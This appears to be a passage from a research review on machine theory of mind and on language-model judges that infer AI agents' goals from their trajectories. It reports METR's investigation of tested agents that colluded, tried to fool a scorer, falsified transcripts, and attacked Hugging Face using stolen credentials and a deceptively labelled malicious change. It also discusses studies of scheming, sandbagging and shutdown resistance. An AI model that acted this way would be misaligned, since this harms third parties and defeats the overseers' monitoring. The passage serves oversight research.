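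### A coherent, abstract and consistent theory

Researchers disagree about what would count as theory of mind in a machine. De Haan and colleagues count a model as having theory of mind if it acts as if it does. Others require the model to reach its answers in roughly the way people do, which is much harder to establish from the answers alone.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two small models and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could recover both what the character believed and what was really true, but this doesn't show how the models used that information.

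In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of mind is a theory of how mental states cause behaviour. It should apply the same principles throughout (coherence), work in different kinds of situation (abstractness) and give matching answers when used to predict an action and to explain it (consistency). They tested GPT-4o on each of these criteria, which don't require a model to resemble people.

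The coherence test uses a character called Jason, who stands beside a closed box. A covered basket is about 50 steps away. Jason believes that each container holds apples, oranges or both. He may like both fruits or only one. The model has to predict which container he will open.

Jason should go to the nearer box unless he thinks it holds only fruit he dislikes and the basket holds some that he likes. There are nine combinations of beliefs about the two containers and three of likes and dislikes, which makes 27. The basket is the better choice in only four:

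- Jason likes only apples, and thinks the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples.
- He likes only apples, and thinks the box holds oranges and the basket holds both.
- The same two cases with apples and oranges exchanged.

A model that always answered "the box" would therefore be right 23 times out of 27, or 85 per cent of the time. But GPT-4o's predictions matched a set of rules based on beliefs, desires and effort more closely than they matched any simpler set, including one that always picks the box. Muchovej and colleagues accept this as evidence that GPT-4o's predictions may be coherent.

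A version of the problem set at a film festival tests abstractness. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each may be action, romance or a mixture. The early film corresponds to the box, the late one to the basket, and waiting replaces walking. A model with a general theory should make the same predictions in both settings.

GPT-4o's answers about Jason and the fruit only partly matched its answers to the corresponding questions about films. The table shows how strongly the two sets of answers correlated.

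| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| The character's action | 0.48 |
| The character's beliefs | 0.78 |
| The character's desires | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

The two settings are less equivalent than Muchovej and colleagues assumed when they expected correlations close to 1. Jason takes one item from a container, so if he likes only apples, a box with both fruits is as good as a box of apples. But someone who likes only action films can't watch just the action half of an action romance. That person could sensibly skip an early action romance and wait for a pure action film, even though Jason should take an apple from the nearer box. Such differences affect at least four of the 27 combinations, and only four call for the basket at all. The study reports no human answers for either setting, so we don't know how close to 1 people's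 correlations would be.

The test of consistency avoids this difficulty because it compares GPT-4o's answers within one setting. Suppose Jason thinks the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, and he walks to the basket. If a model can predict his action from his desires, it should also be able to work backwards. By Bayes' rule,

P(desire given action) = P(action given desire) × P(desire) / P(action).

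Suppose a model gives Jason a 0.9 chance of going to the basket if he likes only apples, 0.1 if he likes only oranges and 0.2 if he likes both. If the three preferences are equally likely beforehand, the chance that he likes only apples after he goes to the basket should be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2), or 0.75. If the model answered 0.3 when asked directly, its answers would be inconsistent.

The researchers also used a more lenient check. They tested whether GPT-4o, given the desire or belief it had inferred, would predict the action that this desire or belief was meant to explain. For example, if the model explains Jason's walk to the basket by saying that he likes only oranges, it should then predict that he would walk to the box, so the explanation fails.

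GPT-4o fell short on both checks in both settings. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions are "unrelated" to its explanations, but a shortfall doesn't support so strong a claim. Still, this is the most convincing part of the study. A high score on false-belief stories shows that a model can predict actions from beliefs, but GPT-4o's results suggest that this doesn't guarantee it can infer beliefs from actions. Interpreting animations requires inferring mental states from actions, mostly desires and intentions, where GPT-4o's answers carried over least from one setting to the other.

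The study used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was not trained to reason at length. The researchers expect other language models to do similarly, but they did not test any.

### Eyes and filmed scenes

Models do much better with pictures that are full of social information. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, participants see 36 photographs of the area around people's eyes and pick one of four words for what each person is thinking or feeling. In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o did better than 51 adults on this test.

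The photographs have been in use for more than twenty years, so GPT-4o could have learned the answers in training. The researchers therefore repeated the study with a newer set, first published in April 2024, about six months after the model's stated training cutoff. The model again did better than people.

When the photographs were upside down, people's scores on the original test fell by about 15 points and GPT-4o's by more than 50. On the newer set, GPT-4o scored below the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing, so it must have been getting some information from the upside-down eyes but misinterpreting it. For example, it tended to label threatening eyes as "scared", the mistake that people were least likely to make.

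To measure how far wrong answers concentrated on one option, Strachan and colleagues ranked the three wrong words for each photograph from most to least popular and fitted

P(x) = e^(−λx) / (e^(−λ) + e^(−2λ) + e^(−3λ)),

where x is the rank. If λ is 0, each wrong word attracts a third of the errors. If λ is 1, the most popular one attracts about 67 per cent and the least popular about 9. GPT-4o's errors were more concentrated than people's, whether the photographs were upright or upside down.

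They take this as a sign that the model processes faces differently. But they compared 200 runs of one model with 200 different people, and one person who took the test many times would also tend to repeat the same mistakes. GPT-4o's errors changed when the faces were upside down, while people's errors stayed similar, which is better evidence of a difference.

In *The next frontier in mindreading?*, Refoua, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a 15-minute film of four people at a dinner party. The film stops 45 times for a question about what someone is feeling, thinking or intending. The model averaged 38.5 correct answers over six runs, compared with 33.19 for a group of 1,230 students. The film is available only to licensed researchers, and the model couldn't identify it, so it is unlikely to have answered from memory.

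Each question has three wrong answers, one for each of three mistakes: reading too much into the character's mind, reading too little into it, and ignoring it altogether.

| Type of error | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) | Students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Too much | 41.0 | 47.0 |
| Too little | 46.2 | 34.8 |
| No mental state | 12.8 | 18.3 |

The difference between the two patterns isn't statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the model errs as people do. The model's percentages come from only 39 errors in six runs of the same questions. Its answers were very similar from run to run, so many of the 39 errors are probably repeats.

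The film also has speech. Refoua and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what the model learned from the pictures from what it learned from the sound. If Gemini could do almost as well from a transcript, the result should be grouped with those from written stories. Testing both Gemini and people on the film without sound would help show how much the pictures contribute.

Photographs of eyes contain no speech, so speech can't explain GPT-4o's result on them. But the web has far more faces with captions describing their expressions than triangles with captions about coaxing. Both tests also provide possible answers, while viewers in the triangles test must answer in their own words.

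### Intentions without viewpoints

*Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* tested 37 vision-language models, which did well at one social task and badly at another. The first task had 100 questions about the intentions of people or cartoon characters, each based on a single picture. All 37 models scored above the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing. Larger models did better, and GPT-4o came close to people.

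The other set was based on Jean Piaget's three-mountain task, in which a child has to say how a miniature landscape looks to someone on the other side. In the new version, a doll looks at a few cans from a different angle, and the AI model has to identify the doll's view. Guessing would be right about 29 per cent of the time. No model beat this, and larger models did no better than small ones.

Gao and colleagues suggest that a model can often infer an intention from the setting. Someone who runs towards a bus with a raised arm probably wants to catch it, and a model can learn this from many similar scenes. But to work out what the doll sees, the model has to do something like mentally rotating the scene.

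A simpler possibility is that the models couldn't see the cans properly. Gao and colleagues reply that poor vision would lead to guessing, but the models scored well below chance. They compare this to young children, who tend to choose the view from their own seat. Counting how many wrong answers matched the model's own view would directly test whether the models make the same mistake. The egocentric errors in the Director Task suggest that they do.

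Across the 37 models, the correlation between scores on the two sets was only 0.03. Gao and colleagues take this to mean that the abilities are largely independent. But every model did badly on viewpoints, and even related abilities will show a weak correlation when one set of scores hardly varies.

These results seem to conflict with those from the triangle clips, where models were poor at inferring intentions. The likely reason is that a picture of someone at a bus stop shows a person and a bus in a familiar situation, and the triangle clips have none of these.

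### Three explanations and how to test them

One explanation for models' difficulty with triangles is that they can reason about persuasion but can't make out the movements that convey it. Their much better scores on written versions of TriangleCOPA are consistent with this, as are their failures on simple questions about direction. Their success with eyes and filmed scenes is only weak evidence against it, because a face can show fear in a single frame, whereas coaxing has to be inferred from how two shapes move over time.

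Another possibility is that tracking a belief, recognising an intention and taking someone's viewpoint are separate abilities that can develop independently. Gao and colleagues' results are the main evidence for this. These abilities may also be separate in people, since it is doubtful that the triangles test itself measures one stable ability.

It is also possible that models have learned verbal patterns that usually lead to the right answer in stories. The altered stories, the errors on true-belief controls and the effect of "thinks" all suggest that this happens at least sometimes. A model with only such patterns would do poorly on animated triangles because there is no text to match.

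Existing studies can't separate these explanations because the stories and the clips differ in subject, format and the kind of answer they need. A better experiment would present the same events in several ways.

The story of John and the book could be shown as an animation in which a triangle puts a dot in the left-hand box and leaves, a circle moves the dot to the right-hand box, and the triangle comes back. Researchers could also describe these movements in neutral sentences, without names or words such as "thinks" and "looks for". They could describe the coaxing clip in the same way, writing that the large triangle moves towards the door and back several times while the small one stays still. The explanations predict different results for these versions.

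| Explanation | Neutral sentences | Animations |
|---|---|---|
| Visual bottleneck | Succeeds on both the belief and the coaxing | Fails on both |
| Separate abilities | Succeeds on one and fails on the other | Shows the same split |
| Learned verbal patterns | Fails on both, despite passing the ordinary stories | Fails on both |

People would also have to take every version. A list of movements is tedious to follow, and if people can't recognise coaxing from it, a model's failure to do so means little. The true-belief control would need its own animation, in which the triangle stays and watches.

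A real model may well have both problems. Its accuracy could drop when the familiar words are removed and drop further when pictures replace the sentences. The size of each drop would indicate how much each problem contributes.

### Whether an illusion can be a standard

Someone might object that triangles have no intentions, so a person who sees one triangle coaxing another is under an illusion. On this view, a model's description that mentions only moving triangles is more accurate than the person's, and it would be odd to give the model a lower score for it.

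John, the character in the false-belief test, doesn't exist either, but a reader isn't deluded for saying that he will look in the box, because the test asks what follows within the story. The makers of the coaxing clip were also telling a story, and a viewer can be right or wrong about it. In PHASE, the goals set in the simulator determine the correct answer. Since people seldom see intentions in the random clips, their answers must depend on features of the movement that a model could detect too.

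The objection is stronger when the model is told only to describe what happens. "The red triangle moves towards the blue one" is then a true and relevant answer, and a model may give it even if it could have described the coaxing. Researchers could ask a model for a plain description and then ask what story the makers of the clip meant to tell. If the second answer is much better, the first answer reflected how the model understood the request.

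It is also fair to object to any test whose only answer key is human opinion, because agreeing with most viewers about the fight in the 1944 film doesn't make a model correct.

Muchovej and colleagues' approach could be used to test models on such clips without a human answer key. A researcher could stop the clip halfway, ask what the large triangle wants, and then ask what it will do if the small one stays put. A model that answers that the large triangle is coaxing the small one should predict that it will try again or give up, while a model that answers that it is guarding the door should predict that it will stay there. If the two answers don't fit together, the model isn't basing its prediction on its explanation. A model could still pass with answers that are consistent but wrong, so the researcher should also check them against the makers' intention where it is known.

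## Language models as judges of what an AI agent is trying to do

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task through actions such as clicking on web pages or running programs. Its trajectory is the record of what it observed, did and wrote. People can't read long trajectories in large numbers, so researchers often give them to another language model, the judge, and ask what happened. To say what the agent was trying to do, the judge has to infer an aim from actions, much as a viewer of the triangles does.

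Suppose a shop asks an agent to answer the 40 unanswered customer emails in its inbox. The trajectory might look like this:

| Step | What the agent saw | What it wrote | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 unanswered emails | "I'll start with the oldest." | Replied to three |
| 2 | 37 unanswered emails | "The count leaves out archived emails." | Archived the other 37 |
| 3 | No unanswered emails | "The inbox is finished." | Ended the task |

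Researchers could ask a judge whether this agent succeeded, what its goal was, or whether it was pursuing a goal at all.

The agent didn't succeed, because 37 customers never got an answer. A judge can work that out by comparing the number of replies with the request.

The agent's goal is less clear, because the failure is consistent with two explanations. The agent may have been trying to bring the count to zero in the easiest way, or it may have taken the other emails for junk and thought the shop would want them archived.

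The agent may also have had no aim beyond the next step. If its training data included many examples of agents archiving old emails, it might archive them here whether or not this served any purpose. To find out, we would need to know what it would do if archiving didn't lower the count. An agent aiming for zero would look for another way to get there, while one repeating a familiar pattern would archive the emails anyway. We can't tell which kind of agent this is from this trajectory, because it shows only one situation.

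### Judging success

The best evidence on judging success comes from agents that use websites. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models. The tasks included shopping, posting on a forum and updating schedules in an IT system.

Six experts in web agents examined the screenshots, actions and written reasoning from each run and decided whether the agent had done what the user asked. When a second expert labelled some of the same runs, the two agreed 89 per cent of the time.

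The researchers then compared 12 judge models with the experts. Precision is the percentage of trajectories the judge labelled successful that the experts also labelled successful. Recall is the percentage of expert-labelled successes that the judge also labelled successful. The table shows some of the results and, for comparison, those of the scoring rules that came with the tasks.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
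|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with the text of the final page | 69.8 | 83.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a screenshot of the final page | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with the text of the final page | 64.3 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.3, with a summary of how the pages changed | 52.5 | 82.4 |
| The tasks' own scoring rules | 83.8 | 55.9 |

No judge model reached 70 per cent precision, so at least three in ten of the trajectories that each one approved were failures. The fixed rules approved fewer failures but rejected many correct answers. For example, one rule accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that gave the same answer.

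The judges still had some skill. On WebArena, one of the five sets of tasks, the four agents succeeded about 38 per cent of the time on average, so a judge that approved everything would have a precision of about 38 per cent. GPT-4o's precision was 70 per cent.

The mistakes also affected some agents more than others. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge put the Qwen agent's success rate at 53 per cent, while the experts put it at 33. It overestimated the GPT-4o agent's rate by less, at 50 per cent instead of 42. As a result, the judge rated the Qwen agent slightly higher than the GPT-4o agent, although the experts found it clearly worse.

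Some of the errors came from the judge missing a detail of the request. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the basket but never bought it, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

In other cases, the judge accepted an agent's false account of what it had done. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column, and the agent opened the second product in the first row. The agent wrote that it had the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

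*BabelJudge* (2026) lists other errors to look for, such as preferring a longer trajectory when the extra steps add nothing, or failing to notice that an agent gave a tool the wrong values. A judge that makes the second error might approve an agent that refunded the correct amount to the wrong customer.

Lù and colleagues also asked the judges whether an agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, which is closer to what a safety researcher would want to know. They report detailed results for just one judge, GPT-4o Mini. Experts found such actions in only about 7 per cent of the trajectories it flagged. This is partly because side effects were rare, so even a modest rate of false alarms produced far more false alarms than real cases.

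These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a current model would be wrong. The scores also don't show whether a judge can infer an agent's goal, because every judge in the study received the user's request and had to decide whether the agent did what the user asked.

### Inferring a goal from actions

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can infer a goal from part of a plan. The model receives the first few moves of a block-stacking puzzle and a list of possible final arrangements, and has to choose the likely ones.

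In one case, the agent picks up block A, puts it on S and then puts C on A. The model correctly chooses the goal that has C on A, A on S and S on H. In another, the model narrows 21 possible goals to eight but gets the answer wrong because it overestimates the importance of block P. In a third, it rates all the goals as equally likely because the moves so far don't favour any of them. This can be correct early in a plan, when several goals would begin with the same move.

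As with PHASE, the model chooses from a list that includes the true goal. A judge reading a real trajectory usually has no such list. If someone wrote one for the email agent with only "answer the customers" and "clear out junk" on it, the judge could not answer that the agent was trying to lower the count.

Any judge is also limited in what it could infer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out conditions under which an observer could, in principle, identify an agent's goal from its behaviour. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to place the agent in new situations. The agent must pursue its goal as well as possible, and in the same way in every situation. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

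If agents always acted optimally, we could conclude that an agent that archives customers' emails isn't trying to answer them. But language-model agents make mistakes, and the agent might want to answer the customers but misunderstand what archiving does. A judge therefore has to weigh whether the agent has an unusual goal or has made an ordinary error.

Researchers can sometimes get better evidence from inside the model. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found internal activity that represented a model's next sub-goal in a coding task. When they transferred that activity to a task in another programming language, the model carried out the same operation in different code. This is evidence that the representation helps cause the action, which a judge can't establish by reading a log.

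### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working separately on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 went on to join the attack.

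METR concluded that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, than in stealing the answers.

That conclusion depends on a mistaken belief. The agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags within hours of starting to communicate, and METR understands that they could have submitted these and passed. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI wasn't running this check, but because of their belief the agents kept looking for a way around it.

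Someone who knew how the scoring really worked would find this behaviour hard to explain without considering what the agents believed, just as with John looking in the box in the false-belief story. Here, though, investigators had to discover the belief themselves in a huge number of records.

Two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes). The investigators couldn't read all this, so they used agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis.

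To study motives, they had these judges read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and tag every reason each agent appeared to have.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, its code or direct access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' trajectories | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
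| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Each agent received nearly four tags on average, so the table can't show which reason mattered most. The judges also chose a main motive for each agent. For about 60 agents this was understanding or getting access to the scorer, and for about 30 it was finding solutions or trajectories.

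METR had no time to check these classifications carefully and warns that they may contain errors. It also found the two main motives hard to tell apart. An agent looking for another agent's trajectory might have wanted to copy the solution, or to see what the scorer accepted. The figures of 60 and 30 are therefore weak evidence of how common each motive was.

The broader finding, that many agents were interested in the scorer, has better support. METR estimates that most message board activity in the day or so before the attack was aimed at making a false solution look genuine. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they would have had little reason to search for real solutions.

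Individual agents often had no clear plan. One that helped lead the attack wrote in its reasoning that other agents' logs might contain new ideas and that it could "help broader ecosystem". METR describes many agents as acting on a general hope of finding something useful to share. A judge that has to name one goal for such an agent may give a more definite answer than the agent's reasoning supports.

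The judges' answers also depended on how the investigators defined what they were looking for. Under a fairly strict definition, at least 20 per cent of the agents clearly wanted to tamper with their own transcripts, compared with around 50 per cent in earlier estimates that used looser definitions. When the investigators searched for agents that had considered alerting a human, a judge flagged ten cases, but only three to six were real.

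### When the agent explains itself

A written TriangleCOPA question can supply an interpretation with one word, such as "hesitates" or "kisses". An agent's trajectory can do this too, because the agent writes about its own actions. Suppose that, before archiving the 37 emails, the email agent had written one of these sentences:

- "The rest are junk, so the shop won't want to answer them."
- "Archiving these will bring the count to zero without any more replies."

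The actions are identical in both versions, but a judge that accepts the first sentence will probably describe a well-meaning agent clearing out junk, while a judge that accepts the second will describe an agent avoiding its work. If the emails were plainly from customers, the first sentence should make the judge suspicious, but the judge has to read the emails to notice the conflict.

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The judge's account didn't make clear that the change was malicious and its description deceptive.

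The investigators then had another judge review the case. It suggested that the earlier account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the message board had approved it. But those agents were taking part in the same unauthorised activity, so their approval didn't make the behaviour less worrying. A second opinion doesn't help much if both judges tend to accept the agent's point of view.

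Results from Lù and colleagues also suggest that judges rely heavily on what an agent did and wrote. The researchers tested GPT-4o Mini as a judge with different information about the final page, where it could check the agent's claims. Its precision was 61 per cent when it saw neither the page's text nor a screenshot, and no higher than 65 per cent in any other version, so seeing the page made little difference. This doesn't show how much the agent's written reasoning contributed, because the actions alone might have been enough for many verdicts. Running the same judge without the reasoning would help to separate the effects of the reasoning and the actions.

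But removing the reasoning altogether would throw away useful evidence. Without it, METR would have had much more trouble discovering what the agents believed about the scorer. Some agents also wrote things that made them look worse. One recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued because the task was impossible and there were "peers doing it".

A judge should check the agent's stated reasoning, which may be incomplete because a model doesn't always mention what influenced its answer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment in which models often changed their answers after receiving a hint but mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases.

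The record of actions can be wrong too. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record. These were small, obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out others that were harder to spot.

A further problem arises when the judge and the agent are the same model. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR used for its analysis. METR noticed no deliberate deception by its judges but wasn't confident that it would have detected any. A judge from a different company would be a useful check, though it might share the tendency to treat what it reads as true.

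### Whether there is a goal at all

A judge may describe a goal well but be wrong that the agent has one. Goal-directedness is how far a system's behaviour results from pursuing a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites earlier work showing that this is measurably different from how well the system performs. An agent can try hard but fail because it lacks the ability, or it can reach the right result by following a fixed routine that happens to suit the task.

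The words a model uses for movement can blur this distinction. In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026), Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki used Gemma 3 12B, a small vision-language model, to guide the evolution of simulated soft-bodied creatures. The model compared two creatures at a time, using four stills of each, and chose the one whose movement better fit a word such as "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". The creatures it chose became the parents of the next generation.

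Over 50 generations, the creatures developed different shapes and movements depending on the word. Those selected for moving weirdly tended to open and close along slits in their bodies, while those selected for moving solemnly were nearly square and changed shape gradually.

Nine students faced the same first-generation choices as the model for three of the words. They agreed with the model on 43 per cent of pairs for "adorably", 62 per cent for "weirdly" and 56 per cent for "solemnly". Chance agreement would average 50 per cent and, with 90 pairs for each word, would usually fall between 40 and 60 per cent. Only "weirdly" is outside that range, and only slightly. The model was consistent enough to steer evolution, but it wasn't a reliable guide to what an individual person would choose.

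The model also had to name the quality behind each choice. For "solemnly", its most common answer was "deliberation". The creatures' muscles expand and contract on a fixed cycle, so the creatures don't deliberate. The model was probably describing a slow, regular style of movement, and Miyazaki and colleagues didn't ask it about intentions. But if a model judging an AI agent used the same word, a reader might take it as a finding about how the agent made its decision.

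### The critics' case and the replies to it

Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that researchers also read too much intention into AI behaviour. They examine studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users don't want. They compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

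Researchers in those projects were impressed when a chimpanzee produced a fitting combination of signs, but they rarely counted how often it produced meaningless ones. Herb Terrace, who had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could use language, reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange.

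Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies on striking stories in a similar way. According to a widely repeated account, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

They also object that studies often fail to rule out simpler explanations. One study of models playing chess against a strong program included unexpected moves in its definition of a "hack" because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also just be playing badly. In a study of models that deliberately underperform, the researchers had instructed the models to give wrong answers, so the results may show only that models follow instructions.

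Even a real conflict between instructions can look more sinister than it is. Suppose a model is told to complete a task at all costs and then told to shut down. If it sometimes keeps working, researchers may say it is resisting shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless story, such as one where the model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the shutdown result is weaker evidence that it wants to keep running.

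This is the same precaution as replacing "chases" with "moves behind" in a description of the triangles.

Their last objection is to verbs such as "knows" and "pretends". A model that can distinguish transcripts of tests from those of ordinary conversations doesn't necessarily know that it is itself being tested. They compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells us little about what the actor wants or will do off stage.

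Summerfield and colleagues criticise the evidence for scheming, but they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They accept that OpenAI's o3 model did try to cheat at chess, since it attempted to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games. They also praise researchers in the field for releasing data and code, and say that more studies now include control conditions.

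The Hugging Face incident a year later avoids some of the problems they describe. Nobody had written a story to tempt the agents into attacking another company. They had been told to use only the specified weakness, so obedience to the original task can't explain the attack. METR also counted cases instead of relying on a few quotations. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in.

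The actor comparison is also less reassuring when an agent has real tools. An actor playing a burglar doesn't break into anyone's house, but these agents did break into Hugging Face's systems, whatever role they may have been playing. The comparison is more useful as a warning that the same model may not behave this way in a different setting.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, but METR's transcripts came almost entirely from the 1,200 or so that used the message board. So the figure of 90 per cent doesn't show how likely such an agent is to attack a company in general. METR also had no comparison group, such as agents that found the board but had tasks they could solve.

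Some agents may have been following instructions from other agents. A researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and the judges found that 25 of the 100 agents had an assignment or an agreed share of the work. For those agents, the explanation "it wanted to understand the scorer" may describe the aim of the project they joined better than any aim of their own.

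A judge that never used words for intentions would make the opposite error, attributing too little intention to the agent. The judge that described the malicious change to the Hugging Face project made this error. METR thought the agent had probably chosen the change's description to avoid detection. A report that said only that the description didn't match the contents would have been accurate, but it would have made a probable deception look like a labelling mistake.

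## How to test a judge on agents whose goals are known

To measure how often a judge model is wrong about an agent's goal, researchers need agents whose goals they already know. PHASE did this for animated shapes by assigning the goals. Researchers could do the same with software agents, then hide the goals from the judge and test whether it can work them out.

### Building the test

Take the shop's inbox again, with 40 unanswered emails. Suppose researchers want to know whether a judge can recognise an agent that is trying to lower the count of unanswered emails. They could write three programs:

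- The goal-pursuing program checks the count after every step and does whatever will lower it fastest.
- The script archives the emails one by one, oldest first, and ignores the count.
- The random program picks each action by chance. The researchers run it many times and keep the runs in which it happened to archive a lot of emails.

Each program works in one of two kinds of inbox. In the ordinary inbox, archived emails drop out of the count and archiving is the quickest action, so the goal-pursuing program and the script do exactly the same things. In the changed inbox, archived emails still count. The goal-pursuing program archives one email and, when the count doesn't change, starts marking emails as answered instead, while the script archives all 40.

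In the ordinary inbox, the goal-pursuing program and the script produce identical records, so no judge can tell them apart from the records alone. These records are still worth including because a judge that does tell them apart must have a clue from somewhere else, such as a file name.

The test would also need agents that run on language models, as real agents do, but their goals are harder to be sure of. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of language models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 of them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. Without this check, researchers using all 13 to test a judge might have marked it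 wrong for failing to see behaviour that wasn't there.

The researchers should then remove the agents' names, their instructions and any reasons they wrote down. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), a language model tried to discover gender or race biases planted in other models. It succeeded more often with models that voiced their bias more often (correlation 0.79). A judge can therefore look good at inferring goals when it is mostly reading the agents' own statements of them. The researchers could also run the judge with the reasons left in and report the two results separately.

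The judge should first describe in its own words what the agent was trying to do, if anything, because a question like "Was this agent trying to lower the count?" gives the goal away. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), which simulated agents finding their way around New York, gave three judge models a much easier task. They rated from 1 to 5 how directly each agent headed for its destination, but they already knew the destination and could read the agent's reasoning. The researchers reported how much the judges agreed and didn't treat the ratings as ground truth.

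People should take the same test. *AuditBench* mentions an earlier exercise in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective, and three of them found it. People can't be tested again once they know the answer, so each round needs new participants.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose the judge gives these results:

| Agents | Flagged as trying to lower the count |
|---|---|
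| Goal-pursuing, ordinary inbox | 45 of 50 |
| Goal-pursuing, changed inbox | 45 of 50 |
| Script, ordinary inbox | 23 of 25 |
| Script, changed inbox | 5 of 25 |
| Random | 2 of 50 |

The judge flagged 90 of the 100 goal-pursuing agents and 30 of the 100 others, so 90 of its 120 flags (75 per cent) were right.

That figure is high only because half the agents in the test have the goal. Suppose that 5 per cent of the agents in actual use have it. Out of 10,000 agents, 500 would have the goal and 9,500 would not:

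- Correct flags: 0.90 × 500 = 450
- False alarms: 0.30 × 9,500 = 2,850
- Share of flags that are right: 450 / (450 + 2,850) = 0.136

So only about 14 per cent of the judge's flags would be right. A flag still raises the chance that an agent has the goal from 5 per cent to 14 per cent. Without a flag, the chance falls to 0.7 per cent (50 of 6,700). The judge could help people decide which trajectories to read, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to shut an agent down.

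Even if the judge flagged all 500 goal-pursuing agents, the share of correct flags would rise only to 15 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 30 to 5 per cent instead would raise it to 49 per cent.

The 30 per cent false-alarm rate also depends on which other agents the researchers included. If those agents all behaved like the random program, the rate would be 4 per cent and 54 per cent of the flags would be right. If they all behaved like the script in the ordinary inbox, the rate would be 92 per cent and only 5 per cent of the flags would be right, no better than picking agents at random. The researchers should report each group separately. Even for a fixed mix, 30 out of 100 is an imprecise estimate. The real rate could plausibly be from 22 to 40 per cent, in which case between about 11 and 18 per cent of the flags would be right.

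Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges in a similar way, but with known faults instead of known goals. A scripted agent handled requests at a simulated customer-support desk and always followed the rules. Mohammadi then made copies of its runs and put one fault in each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The judges received 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones.

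One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge read the same text whether the run was faulty or correct. It flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these faults, depending on the type, and flagged the correct originals just as often. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults of these four types and none of the correct runs. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs was 69 percentage points instead of 100, so the instructions mattered as well as the information.

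A smaller model caught 99 per cent of the faults, but only because it flagged almost everything, including every correct run. It would have seemed the best judge if only the faulty runs had been considered.

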